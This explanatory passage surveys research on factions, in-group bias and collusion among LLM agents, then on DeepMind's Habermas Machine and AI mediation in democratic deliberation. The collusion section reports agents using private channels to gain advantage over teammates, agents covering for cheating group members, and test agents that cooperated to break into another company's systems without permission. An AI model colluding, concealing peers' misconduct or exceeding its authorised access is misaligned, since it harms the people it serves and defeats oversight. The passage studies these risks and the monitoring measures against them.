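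Nine agents elect a leader, who needs seven votes to win. If the agents come from three families of three, two families can supply only six votes, so the winner needs support from all three families. Each agent can write to only two others, so an agent that writes to both of its relatives cannot write to the six agents outside its family.

Del Giudice and colleagues describe an election in which this happened. They had added a science question to the game, and the elected leader's answer became the group's. The agents had to work out how many of the listed stars a telescope in Chile could detect in a one-hour observation. Agent 6, a Qwen model, correctly counted three. It voted for agent 3 on the grounds that "Qwen models are usually reliable", and wrote only to agents 3 and 5, the other two Qwen models.

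In the next round, agent 6 received messages only from those two, and both gave the answer as two stars. They disagreed about which two, but agent 6 treated their answers as a consensus and changed its own. In round nine, agent 3 won the election with seven of the nine votes, and the group gave the wrong answer.

A single election can't show that the label caused the mistake, since agent 3 had also argued that one star was too bright to observe. The results over all 198 questions are better evidence. Groups of nine were right 81.8 per cent of the time without labels and 75.0 per cent with them. For groups of 12, the figures were 72.2 and 64.1 per cent.

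### What division costs

In the two original games, groups with true labels needed about 30 per cent more rounds on average and generated 55 per cent more tokens than groups without labels. Their average success rate was 81 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the unlabelled groups. These rates leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, in which nearly every group failed.

| Game and number of agents | Success without → with labels | Average rounds without → with labels |
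|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 |
| Leader Election, 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 |
| Leader Election, 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 |
| Exclusion, 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 |
| Exclusion, 12 | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 |
| Exclusion, 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 |

In the smallest elections, labels mostly delayed agreement. In larger groups they more often prevented it, perhaps because a candidate had to win over more factions.

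Some of the effect may come from the instructions. In Leader Election, agents were told that the winner would speak to humans for the whole group and relay their orders, which could give an agent a reason to want a relative in the post. They were also told that the process would end if nobody won, so they had little reason to compromise. But Exclusion had neither feature and its factions were stronger, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

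All the models were fairly small, and the agents only exchanged text. The experiments did not include the leading closed models or agents that do practical work for people.

### Labels and experience

Results from newer and larger models are more complicated. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents in two arbitrary groups spent ten rounds dividing points between members of their own group and the other group. Chen then gave each agent separate decisions, with and without labels and with and without a record of those rounds.

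The bias produced by a label alone depended heavily on whether agents could keep points for themselves. Bias was the number of points an agent gave to its own group minus the number it gave to the other, so an agent that gave eight and two had a bias of six. Among the twelve models with a clear label effect, the median bias was about six points when agents had to give away all ten points and about two when they could keep points for themselves.

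Experience then had a larger effect. In eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models, a record of the earlier rounds added roughly 3.5 to 8 points of bias, and most models extended that bias to strangers with the same label. To find out why, Chen gave agents artificial records. They showed almost no bias after seeing both groups share equally, and favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so.

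GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided the points almost evenly in ordinary play, whatever the labels. But when they were given an artificial record of groups favouring themselves, Astra and Sonnet gave their own group between five and six points more than the other, while Opus's split hardly changed. An even-handed model may therefore become partisan if a developer places it among partisan agents.

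The two studies are compatible. Agents in the voting games lost nothing by supporting a relative, and Chen found that labels had the most influence under that condition. Those games also lasted up to 20 or 30 rounds, long enough for a slight early preference to become a pattern that others copied. Chen's results also depend on wording, since the effect of experience disappeared in some of the smaller models when the prompt was plainer.

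### From biased agents to a divided population

In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues used a mathematical model to study how individual bias affects a whole population. They simulated 100 agents, each a simple learning program with opinions on a set of yes-or-no issues and a level of trust in every other agent. At each step, one agent states an opinion and another hears it. Agreement raises the listener's trust in the speaker. The listener's opinion moves towards that of a trusted speaker and away from that of a distrusted one.

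Each agent also has one of two meaningless labels, A or B. The researchers then varied two quantities. The strength of bias, *b*, is how far a label changes the agreement that a listener perceives:

perceived agreement = actual agreement + *b* if the labels match, or − *b* if they differ.

Suppose a listener mildly disagrees with a speaker, at −0.3, and *b* is 0.5. If the speaker shares the listener's label, perceived agreement is +0.2 and trust rises. If the same words come from a speaker with the other label, perceived agreement is −0.8 and trust falls. The second quantity is the share of agents with this bias. The rest ignore labels.

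Different combinations of the two quantities led to four outcomes:

| Bias in the population | Whom agents trust | How opinions divide |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak, or very rare | Those who agree with them | Into two camps unrelated to labels |
| In favour of one's own label, and common | Their own label | Largely along the labels |
| Strong, but only in part of the population | Their own label | Into camps unrelated to labels |
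| In favour of the other label, and common | The other label | Into no consistent camps |

In the third outcome, when half the agents had a bias of strength 1, trust followed the labels but opinions did not. The measure linking opinions to labels was 0.03, compared with 0.60 when all agents had a bias of 0.5. An auditor who looked only at the agents' opinions would see no sign that they were discriminating.

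In the first outcome, the population polarised even without any bias, which limits what hiding labels can achieve. Agreement and trust reinforced each other until two camps had formed. Testing agents individually can show how strong their bias is, but not which of these states they will reach as a group.

The agents in this simulation were much simpler than language models. Caticha and colleagues checked the learning rule against a language model, and the rule correctly predicted the direction of 94.7 per cent of 550 changes in opinion and 86.0 per cent of 712 changes in trust. That supports the rule for single exchanges, but nobody has yet shown that populations of language models settle into the same four states.

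### Whether agents treat people as outsiders

The most important division for manipulation is between AI systems and people. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 agents into two groups and had them choose among 13 ways of dividing points between two recipients. Agents favoured their own group when the other group was also AI. When the researchers told them that the other group was human, the bias disappeared, but it could return when the agents were unsure whether this was true.

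Wang and colleagues think the models have learned to treat people fairly, but do so only when they recognise that they are dealing with a person. An agent that handles complaints or distributes help could therefore treat people worse if it mistook them for other agents.

Fair treatment doesn't guarantee that agents give people's statements equal weight. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven others. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3 per cent of the time when the seven were unlabelled, 17.4 per cent when they were labelled "AI assistant" and 11.8 per cent when they were labelled "human participant". The increase with the AI label was statistically significant, but the small decrease with the human label could be due to chance.

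All the answers in this comparison were wrong, so the models' lower trust in people did no harm. If the models also trusted people less when people were right, a group of agents might keep repeating an error after a person had pointed it out. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they followed an unlabelled wrong majority only 6.7 per cent of the time, and most of the differences between groups disappeared.

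### Hiding labels from agents but not from people

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend that agents see what other agents can do but not which model they run on. The software that coordinates the agents would keep the full record, which people could use to find faults and hold companies responsible. Hiding the model labels has little downside, and it was enough to prevent factions in the voting games.

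This is compatible with demands for transparency if the record reaches people who can act on it. A reader or auditor may need to know that four agreeing agents were copies of one model, because their agreement is weak evidence. The agents don't need that information if the coordinating software accounts for the duplication when it combines their answers. But the software usually belongs to the provider, so outsiders also need access to the record to detect steering.

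Hiding group labels is less effective when agents have worked together for a long time. Chen found that agents with a shared history continued to favour members of their own group after the labels were removed, because they recognised the names. Giving those members new names removed nearly all of this bias in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. However, names also let agents remember who has been reliable, so constantly changing them would remove this protection. When an outsider had been generous and a member of the agent's own group had been mean, the 11 stronger models favoured the outsider.

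Agents that meet on the open internet have no shared coordinator, and they may need to prove whom they represent. Instructions could help in such cases. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents fictional personalities and tested three ways to stop them favouring agents with similar personalities. Telling the agent to judge arguments on their merits and ignore who made them was the simplest method and worked best. Removing the personality descriptions also reduced the bias almost to zero.

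The experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that an agent should know it is dealing with a person when it decides how to treat them. But it may judge a claim more fairly if it doesn't know whether a person or an AI system made it. A developer could hide this information while the agent weighs evidence and reveal it before the agent acts. The marks that EU law requires on AI-written text could complicate this, because the agent might read them.

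### The case for preventing factions

Factions can keep accurate information from the agents that need it. In the experiments by Lei and colleagues, agents that had first answered a question correctly were more likely to adopt a wrong answer from an agent with a similar personality than from one with a different personality. Two of the three models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, largely ignored correct answers from agents with different personalities. GPT-4o's bias was stronger on subjects where it was less accurate.

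A correction can backfire when it comes from another group. Soffer and colleagues added one agent with the right answer to a wrong majority from the model's own group. An agent labelled as a member of the same group made almost no difference, but one labelled as a member of the other group raised the rate at which models followed the majority from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent. In people, by contrast, a single ally with the right answer greatly reduces conformity.

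A manipulator could also exploit labels. To get a group of Qwen agents to accept a false story, they could label the agents telling it as Qwen models. Those agents would not need to run on Qwen, because Del Giudice and colleagues found that false labels worked on agents much as true ones did. Hiding labels, or verifying them independently, would make this harder.

### The case against: rivals can expose each other

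Groups with different aims have a reason to point out each other's mistakes, so rivalry can be useful under rules such as those of AI debate. If a developer removes every sign of division, users may see a confident answer with no warning that the agents disagreed. A united group also gives a manipulator a single target, which decentralised control is meant to avoid.

The most serious objection is that agents that cooperate well may collude against the people they serve. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on separate tasks worked together to break into another company's systems without permission. Preventing factions would not have addressed this, because the agents' cooperation was the problem.

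*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion by how much a coalition harms the group's intended goal. If a team of agents would normally score 90 out of 100 on a task but scores 75 when two members pursue their own plan, the loss is 15 points. The researchers also measure whether the coalition did better than the other agents, and have an AI judge read the coalition's messages for signs of a plot.

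Researchers gave two agents in a cooperative team a private channel without telling them to collude. The pair gained an advantage over the rest of the team in 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence of collusion, because about half the models would show some gain by chance if the channel had no effect. The channel also let the two agents communicate more, which could have helped them without any collusion. An AI judge found clearly more signs of collusion in only two models. When the researchers told the pair to put its own rewards first, the pair gained an advantage in 15 of the 19 models, and the judge found clearly more signs of collusion in 15 as well.

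In another test, several agents repeated the false claim that a colleague would be away all week. The more agents repeated it, the more the others believed it, but the quality of the final meeting schedule often changed much less. A company that checked only how well its agents did their job could therefore miss a successful campaign to mislead them.

Loyalty to a group can also stop its members from criticising one another. In one of Chen's experiments, an agent learned that a member of its group had cheated, and could give up a point to disown that member publicly. With 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, nearly all agents did so. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share of agents that disowned the member fell to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1, 42 per cent for GPT-4o and 8 per cent for o3. A developer who relies on agents to report one another would need to test them in groups that tolerate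 misconduct.

The choice of models may offer some protection. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes tools that work only if two agents both agree to use them, so one model that refuses can block most alliances. If two models each independently accept 80 per cent of the time, they form an alliance 64 per cent of the time. If one accepts only 5 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 4 per cent. This is another reason to mix models from different developers, even though visible differences between them can create factions.

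### Cooperation that includes people

Research on cooperative AI studies how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. Its methods need a clear statement of whose goals count. Nakamura and colleagues use a measure under which a team has not colluded if it faithfully pursues the goal its designer set. If a provider set agents the goal of making one party look good, they could cooperate to mislead every reader and the measure would show no loss. The goal must therefore include the interests of the people who receive the information, and someone other than the provider should be able to inspect it.

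Several proposals concern how agents exchange information. Soffer and colleagues recommend that each agent record its own answer before seeing the others', and that the system weigh evidence instead of claimed credentials. In the telescope election, such a record would have preserved agent 6's correct count and let a person see later that the agent changed its answer after hearing from two relatives.

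Nakamura and colleagues suggest checking agents' claims against shared records, monitoring private channels and preserving ways for agents to check one another. They tested the first two measures, and both significantly reduced collusion. They also suggest closer supervision of agents that control something everyone needs. In their simulated hospital, coalitions achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent in charge of supplies. In a news service, the equivalent might be the agent that decides which sources the others see.

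Drawing on a 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Caticha and colleagues argue that developers must test a group of agents as a whole. If agents begin to trust one another according to labels, a developer could change who communicates with whom, what the agents remember or which models take part. Chen's results suggest that developers should pay particular attention to the first few rounds, since agents copy the behaviour they see, and that agents should correct misconduct openly. After members of a group mistreated one of their own, a public reprimand from the other members restored the victim's attachment to the group better than an apology or repayment on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

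None of these measures gives people a say unless the system also shows them where its agents disagree. Suppose four agents prepare an answer to a voter's question about housing, and three agree while the fourth finds a reliable source that contradicts them. If the system is designed only for agreement among agents, the three would probably outvote the fourth, whereas a system designed to cooperate with the voter would show the source and explain the dispute. Voters don't have time to settle every small disagreement, so someone has to decide which ones they see. A provider that wants to steer the answer could use that choice to hide the most important source.

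## The Habermas Machine, an AI that drafts common ground

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that reads the opinions of people who disagree and drafts a statement they might all accept. DeepMind named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about the role of public discussion in democracy. Unlike the faction experiments, which concerned cooperation among agents, it is meant to produce cooperation among people. It might help a divided public find agreement, but whoever runs it controls how that agreement is worded.

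### From private opinions to a group statement

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the machine on groups of about five people. Suppose the question is whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to write a short private opinion, usually a position and a reason for it.

A language model then writes 16 drafts of a group statement. DeepMind had trained this model on statements that earlier groups rated highly. A second, smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The machine repeats this simulated election to produce several winning statements. The group's members then rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.

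Each person then writes a private criticism of the favourite. The machine uses the criticisms and the original opinions to write revised statements, which people also rank. Finally, they choose between the original favourite and the top-ranked revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question. Participants never talk to one another and learn about the others' views only through the machine's statements. This is a form of caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each side separately.

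### How the voting rule affects the result

A predecessor of the machine combined scores instead of rankings. Suppose it predicts how strongly three people would agree with three drafts, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Draft | Ana | Ben | Cara | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Lower the voting age to 16 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5.0 | 1 |
| B: Lower it for local elections first | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 |
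| C: Keep it at 18 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4.7 | 3 |

Ana and Ben both put draft A first and nobody puts draft B first, but B wins because it has the highest average. B also wins under a rule that considers only the least satisfied person. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) calls the first rule utilitarian and the second Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls.

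Rules based on scores reward exaggeration. If Ana wrote as though draft B were intolerable, the model might predict a score of 1 for her. B's average would fall to 4.0, and her favourite, draft A, would win.

The Habermas Machine itself uses the Schulze method, which considers only the order in which people rank drafts and compares the drafts two at a time. A draft that more than half the group puts first always wins, so A would win in this example. A compromise can still win when no draft has a majority of first places. Suppose two people in a group of five rank the drafts A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. Draft B has the fewest first places, but it wins because it beats both A and C by three votes to two. If no draft beats all the others, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories that link the drafts.

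The Schulze method also prevents very similar drafts from splitting their supporters' votes, which is useful when one model writes all 16. Unlike the bridging formula in Community Notes, it doesn't require approval from opposing camps.

### What the 2024 experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most recruited through an online research platform. In one experiment, one member of each of 75 six-person groups acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants compared a statement from the mediator with one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time.

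The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and this experiment left out the criticism stage. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no clear difference in how fairly the statements summarised opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The machine had a more obvious advantage in speed, taking seconds while people took several minutes.

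Criticism improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment where everyone wrote criticisms but the machine used them for only some of the revisions. People preferred the revisions that used the criticisms.

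The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In the first set of groups, the share with all members on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. The 372 people who read one another's opinions without a mediator showed no such change. Views converged similarly when the group preferred a human mediator's statement, so mediation itself may matter more than whether a machine does it.

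The researchers measured how the machine treated dissent using software that places a text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the criticism stage. Even so, people were more likely to move towards the majority's side than the minority's. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

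In 2023, the researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Its members discussed nine issues in small groups, without the expert evidence that such assemblies usually hear. On five issues, the groups' views tended to shift in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change.

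Either good discussion or a slant in the machine could explain these shifts. The researchers found no clear sign that groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way, which is evidence against an obvious slant. But the test measured only how far a statement leaned for or against a proposal, so it could miss a statement that sounded balanced but left out one side's best argument.

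### Where mediation could fit in a democracy

The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues starts from a problem described by the political scientist James Fishkin. Ideally, everyone in a democracy would take part, have equal influence and think carefully, but it is hard to achieve all three at once. Elections include millions of people but require little discussion. A citizens' assembly has room for only a few people, who discuss an issue at length. An AI mediator might let far more people deliberate.

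Tessler and colleagues suggest using such mediators in online forums, school boards and neighbourhood associations, and perhaps in negotiations over the text of a law. The machine's statements would be proposals that people could change or reject, and a human facilitator could edit them before the group saw them.

The 2024 study tested groups of no more than five. With larger groups, statements may become bland, and it is hard to check whether a statement meant to reflect 1,000 opinions includes views that nobody expressed. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine these statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But a view held by one person at each table could be left out of all 100 table statements and never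 reach the second level, even though 100 residents hold it.

The quality of the result also depends on how well informed the participants are and how accurately the model predicts their rankings. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so if a propaganda campaign has misled most of a group, the agreed statement may repeat the falsehood. The predictions may be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English, which would give them less influence without their knowledge. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them.

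### Trials by public bodies

Governments have begun to try related tools. The DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *Bowser Administration Announces First-of-Its-Kind AI Pilot Program of New Platform* (2025) presents Washington as the first American city to use deliberation.io, a platform for large online discussions. StateScoop reported after four months that residents had anonymously shared opinions, voted on comments and answered follow-up questions about how far the city should support AI innovation. The city's technology office said the platform had helped officials understand residents' views, but the office had also helped build it. Lula Chen, one of the researchers behind the platform, describes it in The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* as "very much in the building stage" and hopes to test it on higher-stakes policy questions.

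Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a British trial called Waves, with a budget of €1 million. In the first phase, more than 1,200 residents of the London borough of Camden answered a simple question about adult social care. Answering a question is much easier than agreeing on a text, so this turnout is little evidence of whether mediation works at that scale. According to mySociety, the trial was then due to move to South Staffordshire, where the council is preparing its next local plan. New Local, one of the partners, has brought together 25 councils to learn from the results.

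Waves combines two existing discussion platforms with new open-source software. The Civic Tech Field Guide lists Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, as the funder of Waves. Google is therefore connected to both Waves and the Habermas Machine, which are separate projects.

### AI representatives that deliberate for people

An AI mediator still requires people to read, write and vote. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce that work with AI agents that take part in discussions on a person's behalf. Their public website had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents when they wrote their report.

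An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It looks through the open discussions at intervals the user chooses and joins those for which its notes seem sufficient. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the draft statements and may add a draft of its own. The website uses the Schulze method to pick the winner, and recalculates the result whenever an agent joins or a user makes a correction. A user can be represented in a discussion without being present or even knowing about it.

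Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were less varied than those written after an interview on the topic. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the average similarity between opinions in the same discussion was 0.745 from notes alone and 0.649 after an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Opinions from agents that users ran outside the website, probably on a wider range of models, were just as similar, at 0.747. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive.

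Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to do one may have unusual views. Still, the results suggest that a model's own tendencies fill the gaps in its information about its user. A council could then receive thousands of similar opinions and mistake the models' tendencies for public agreement.

Users could edit or withdraw anything their agent had written, and received a weekly email asking them to review one of its actions. Only 8 of 91 users revised an opinion. Some of the rest may have been satisfied, but others probably never looked, which is a familiar weakness of human oversight. Correcting an agent's notes changed only what it wrote later, so its mistakes in earlier discussions remained unless the user found and fixed each one.

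### Whether consensus is the right goal

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate but questions what kind of agreement a machine for generating consensus would produce, and how inclusive and rational it would be. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, takes this argument to mean that aiming for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views through discussion.

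A statement can also win broad support by avoiding the dispute. Landlords and tenants might all endorse "housing should be fair and affordable" while disagreeing about rent control. Their disagreement comes partly from opposing interests, and better wording won't remove it. A government that treated the statement as the public's answer could ignore the conflict.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's design contains political assumptions, including one about who sets the agenda. In DeepMind's experiments, researchers wrote example questions, used a language model to generate more, and removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. The examples included whether horoscopes are good for people and whether to "further increase" taxes on corporations, which may imply that such taxes have already gone up. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that groups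 could choose their own questions and still use the machine.

The criticism of private participation concerns the machine itself, because people state opinions and rank drafts but never have to defend a position to someone who disagrees. Parties, trade unions and other organisations that normally connect citizens with government have no role. Palomo Hernández also argues that DeepMind misunderstood Habermas, who thought that people should enter a discussion open to agreement but did not have to reach it, and that any conclusion should remain open to challenge. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) extends the criticism to the wider belief that technology can fix democracy's problems.

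DeepMind's researchers reply that common ground need not mean a shared opinion. People may endorse a statement because it describes a range of views fairly, and they may still disagree afterwards. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues suggested statements that set out where a group agrees and where it still disagrees, which could set the agenda for a later debate or vote. This answers much of the objection in principle, but the 2024 experiments rewarded statements for winning approval, and people may be less likely to approve of a statement that describes their disagreements frankly.

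AI can also help people discuss politics without seeking consensus. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, ran a randomised trial of an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages in divisive online conversations. When one person had access to the assistant, the other person had a higher opinion of the conversation, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. The participants' own positions on policy did not change, which is reassuring for anyone worried about manipulation.

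### The mediator as a point of control

Whoever runs a mediator can influence the result through the question, the drafting instructions, the predictions or the voting rule. Suppose a council asks 1,000 residents about a new road and secretly instructs the machine to leave out complaints about the cost. A resident who had raised the cost would notice the omission, but might conclude that hardly anyone else mentioned it. Residents who can't read one another's opinions can't tell a steered statement from a fair one. Voting gives them limited protection because they can rank only the drafts they receive.

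The 2024 results suggest that such steering could affect what people think as well as what the group appears to think. In two-thirds of the discussions, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. In 30 per cent, they reported moving closer to the group. This is a success if the statement is fair, but participants might trust a steered statement in the same way.

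Tessler and colleagues found that 96 per cent of the machine's statements fell within the range of the group's opinions. That rules out most extreme distortions, but in a divided group the range may run from strong support to strong opposition, so a statement could be heavily slanted and still fall within it. The 2024 experiments did not include a direct test, in which researchers would secretly slant some statements and record how many people noticed.

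Tessler and colleagues warn that participants may also try to manipulate the statement by misrepresenting their opinions, and could learn from repeated use which tactics work. The Schulze method limits the benefit of exaggeration but doesn't remove it, because the predicted rankings still depend on what people write.

### Ways to limit that control

Zaghouani proposes letting participants trace each part of a statement to the opinions behind it. The software would remove one person's contribution, rewrite the passage and check whether it changed. Each statement would also include a "tension" line listing conflicts the group had not resolved. Participants could challenge passages that misrepresented them, and no statement would become final without human approval. These ideas directly address the omitted complaints about the road, but they are still a plan for future tests.

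Several mediators could each draft a statement from the same opinions, so that no single mediator controlled the wording. The 2024 comparison with human mediators tested a simple version of this. Groups chose the human mediator's statement over the AI's 44 per cent of the time, so the second draft gave them a real alternative. Using AI mediators from different companies would protect people less if the models shared a political slant, as the Oversight Board's test suggests some do.

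Habermolt went further by letting every agent write drafts. Low and colleagues used two AI judges to compare its winning statements with those from nine other methods in ten discussions. One judge found Habermolt's winner more representative of the agents' views than a single model's summary in 62 per cent of the comparisons it could settle, and the other did in 93 per cent. A single model instructed to be specific wrote the most practical statements, but the judges disagreed sharply about how representative those were, giving them win rates of 26 and 87 per cent against the same summary. No humans judged the statements, so the experiment can't show whether the users would have felt better represented.

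Zaghouani cites a benchmark in which picking the best of several AI answers did far better than having AI models deliberate. A public body might therefore do better to collect separate drafts and let people choose than to have several AI mediators negotiate one text.

Publishing the code and data would let outsiders check parts of the process. DeepMind has released its questions and the human responses it used for training and evaluation. If an organiser also published the rankings from a real discussion, anyone could recalculate which statement won, as researchers have done with Community Notes ratings. The drafting stage is harder to check because a language model can write something different each time, and outsiders can't tell from published code which instructions the organiser used. Releasing the original opinions would help, but some participants would not want strangers to read them.

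The 2024 experiments already included a final human vote. People preferred the revised statements, which shows that a vote can distinguish better drafts from worse ones, but the same machine wrote both options. Palomo Hernández objects that the design leaves no way to end a discussion by recognising that the sides can't be reconciled. An option to reject both statements would meet part of that objection and prevent an organiser from presenting the less unpopular draft as the will of the group.
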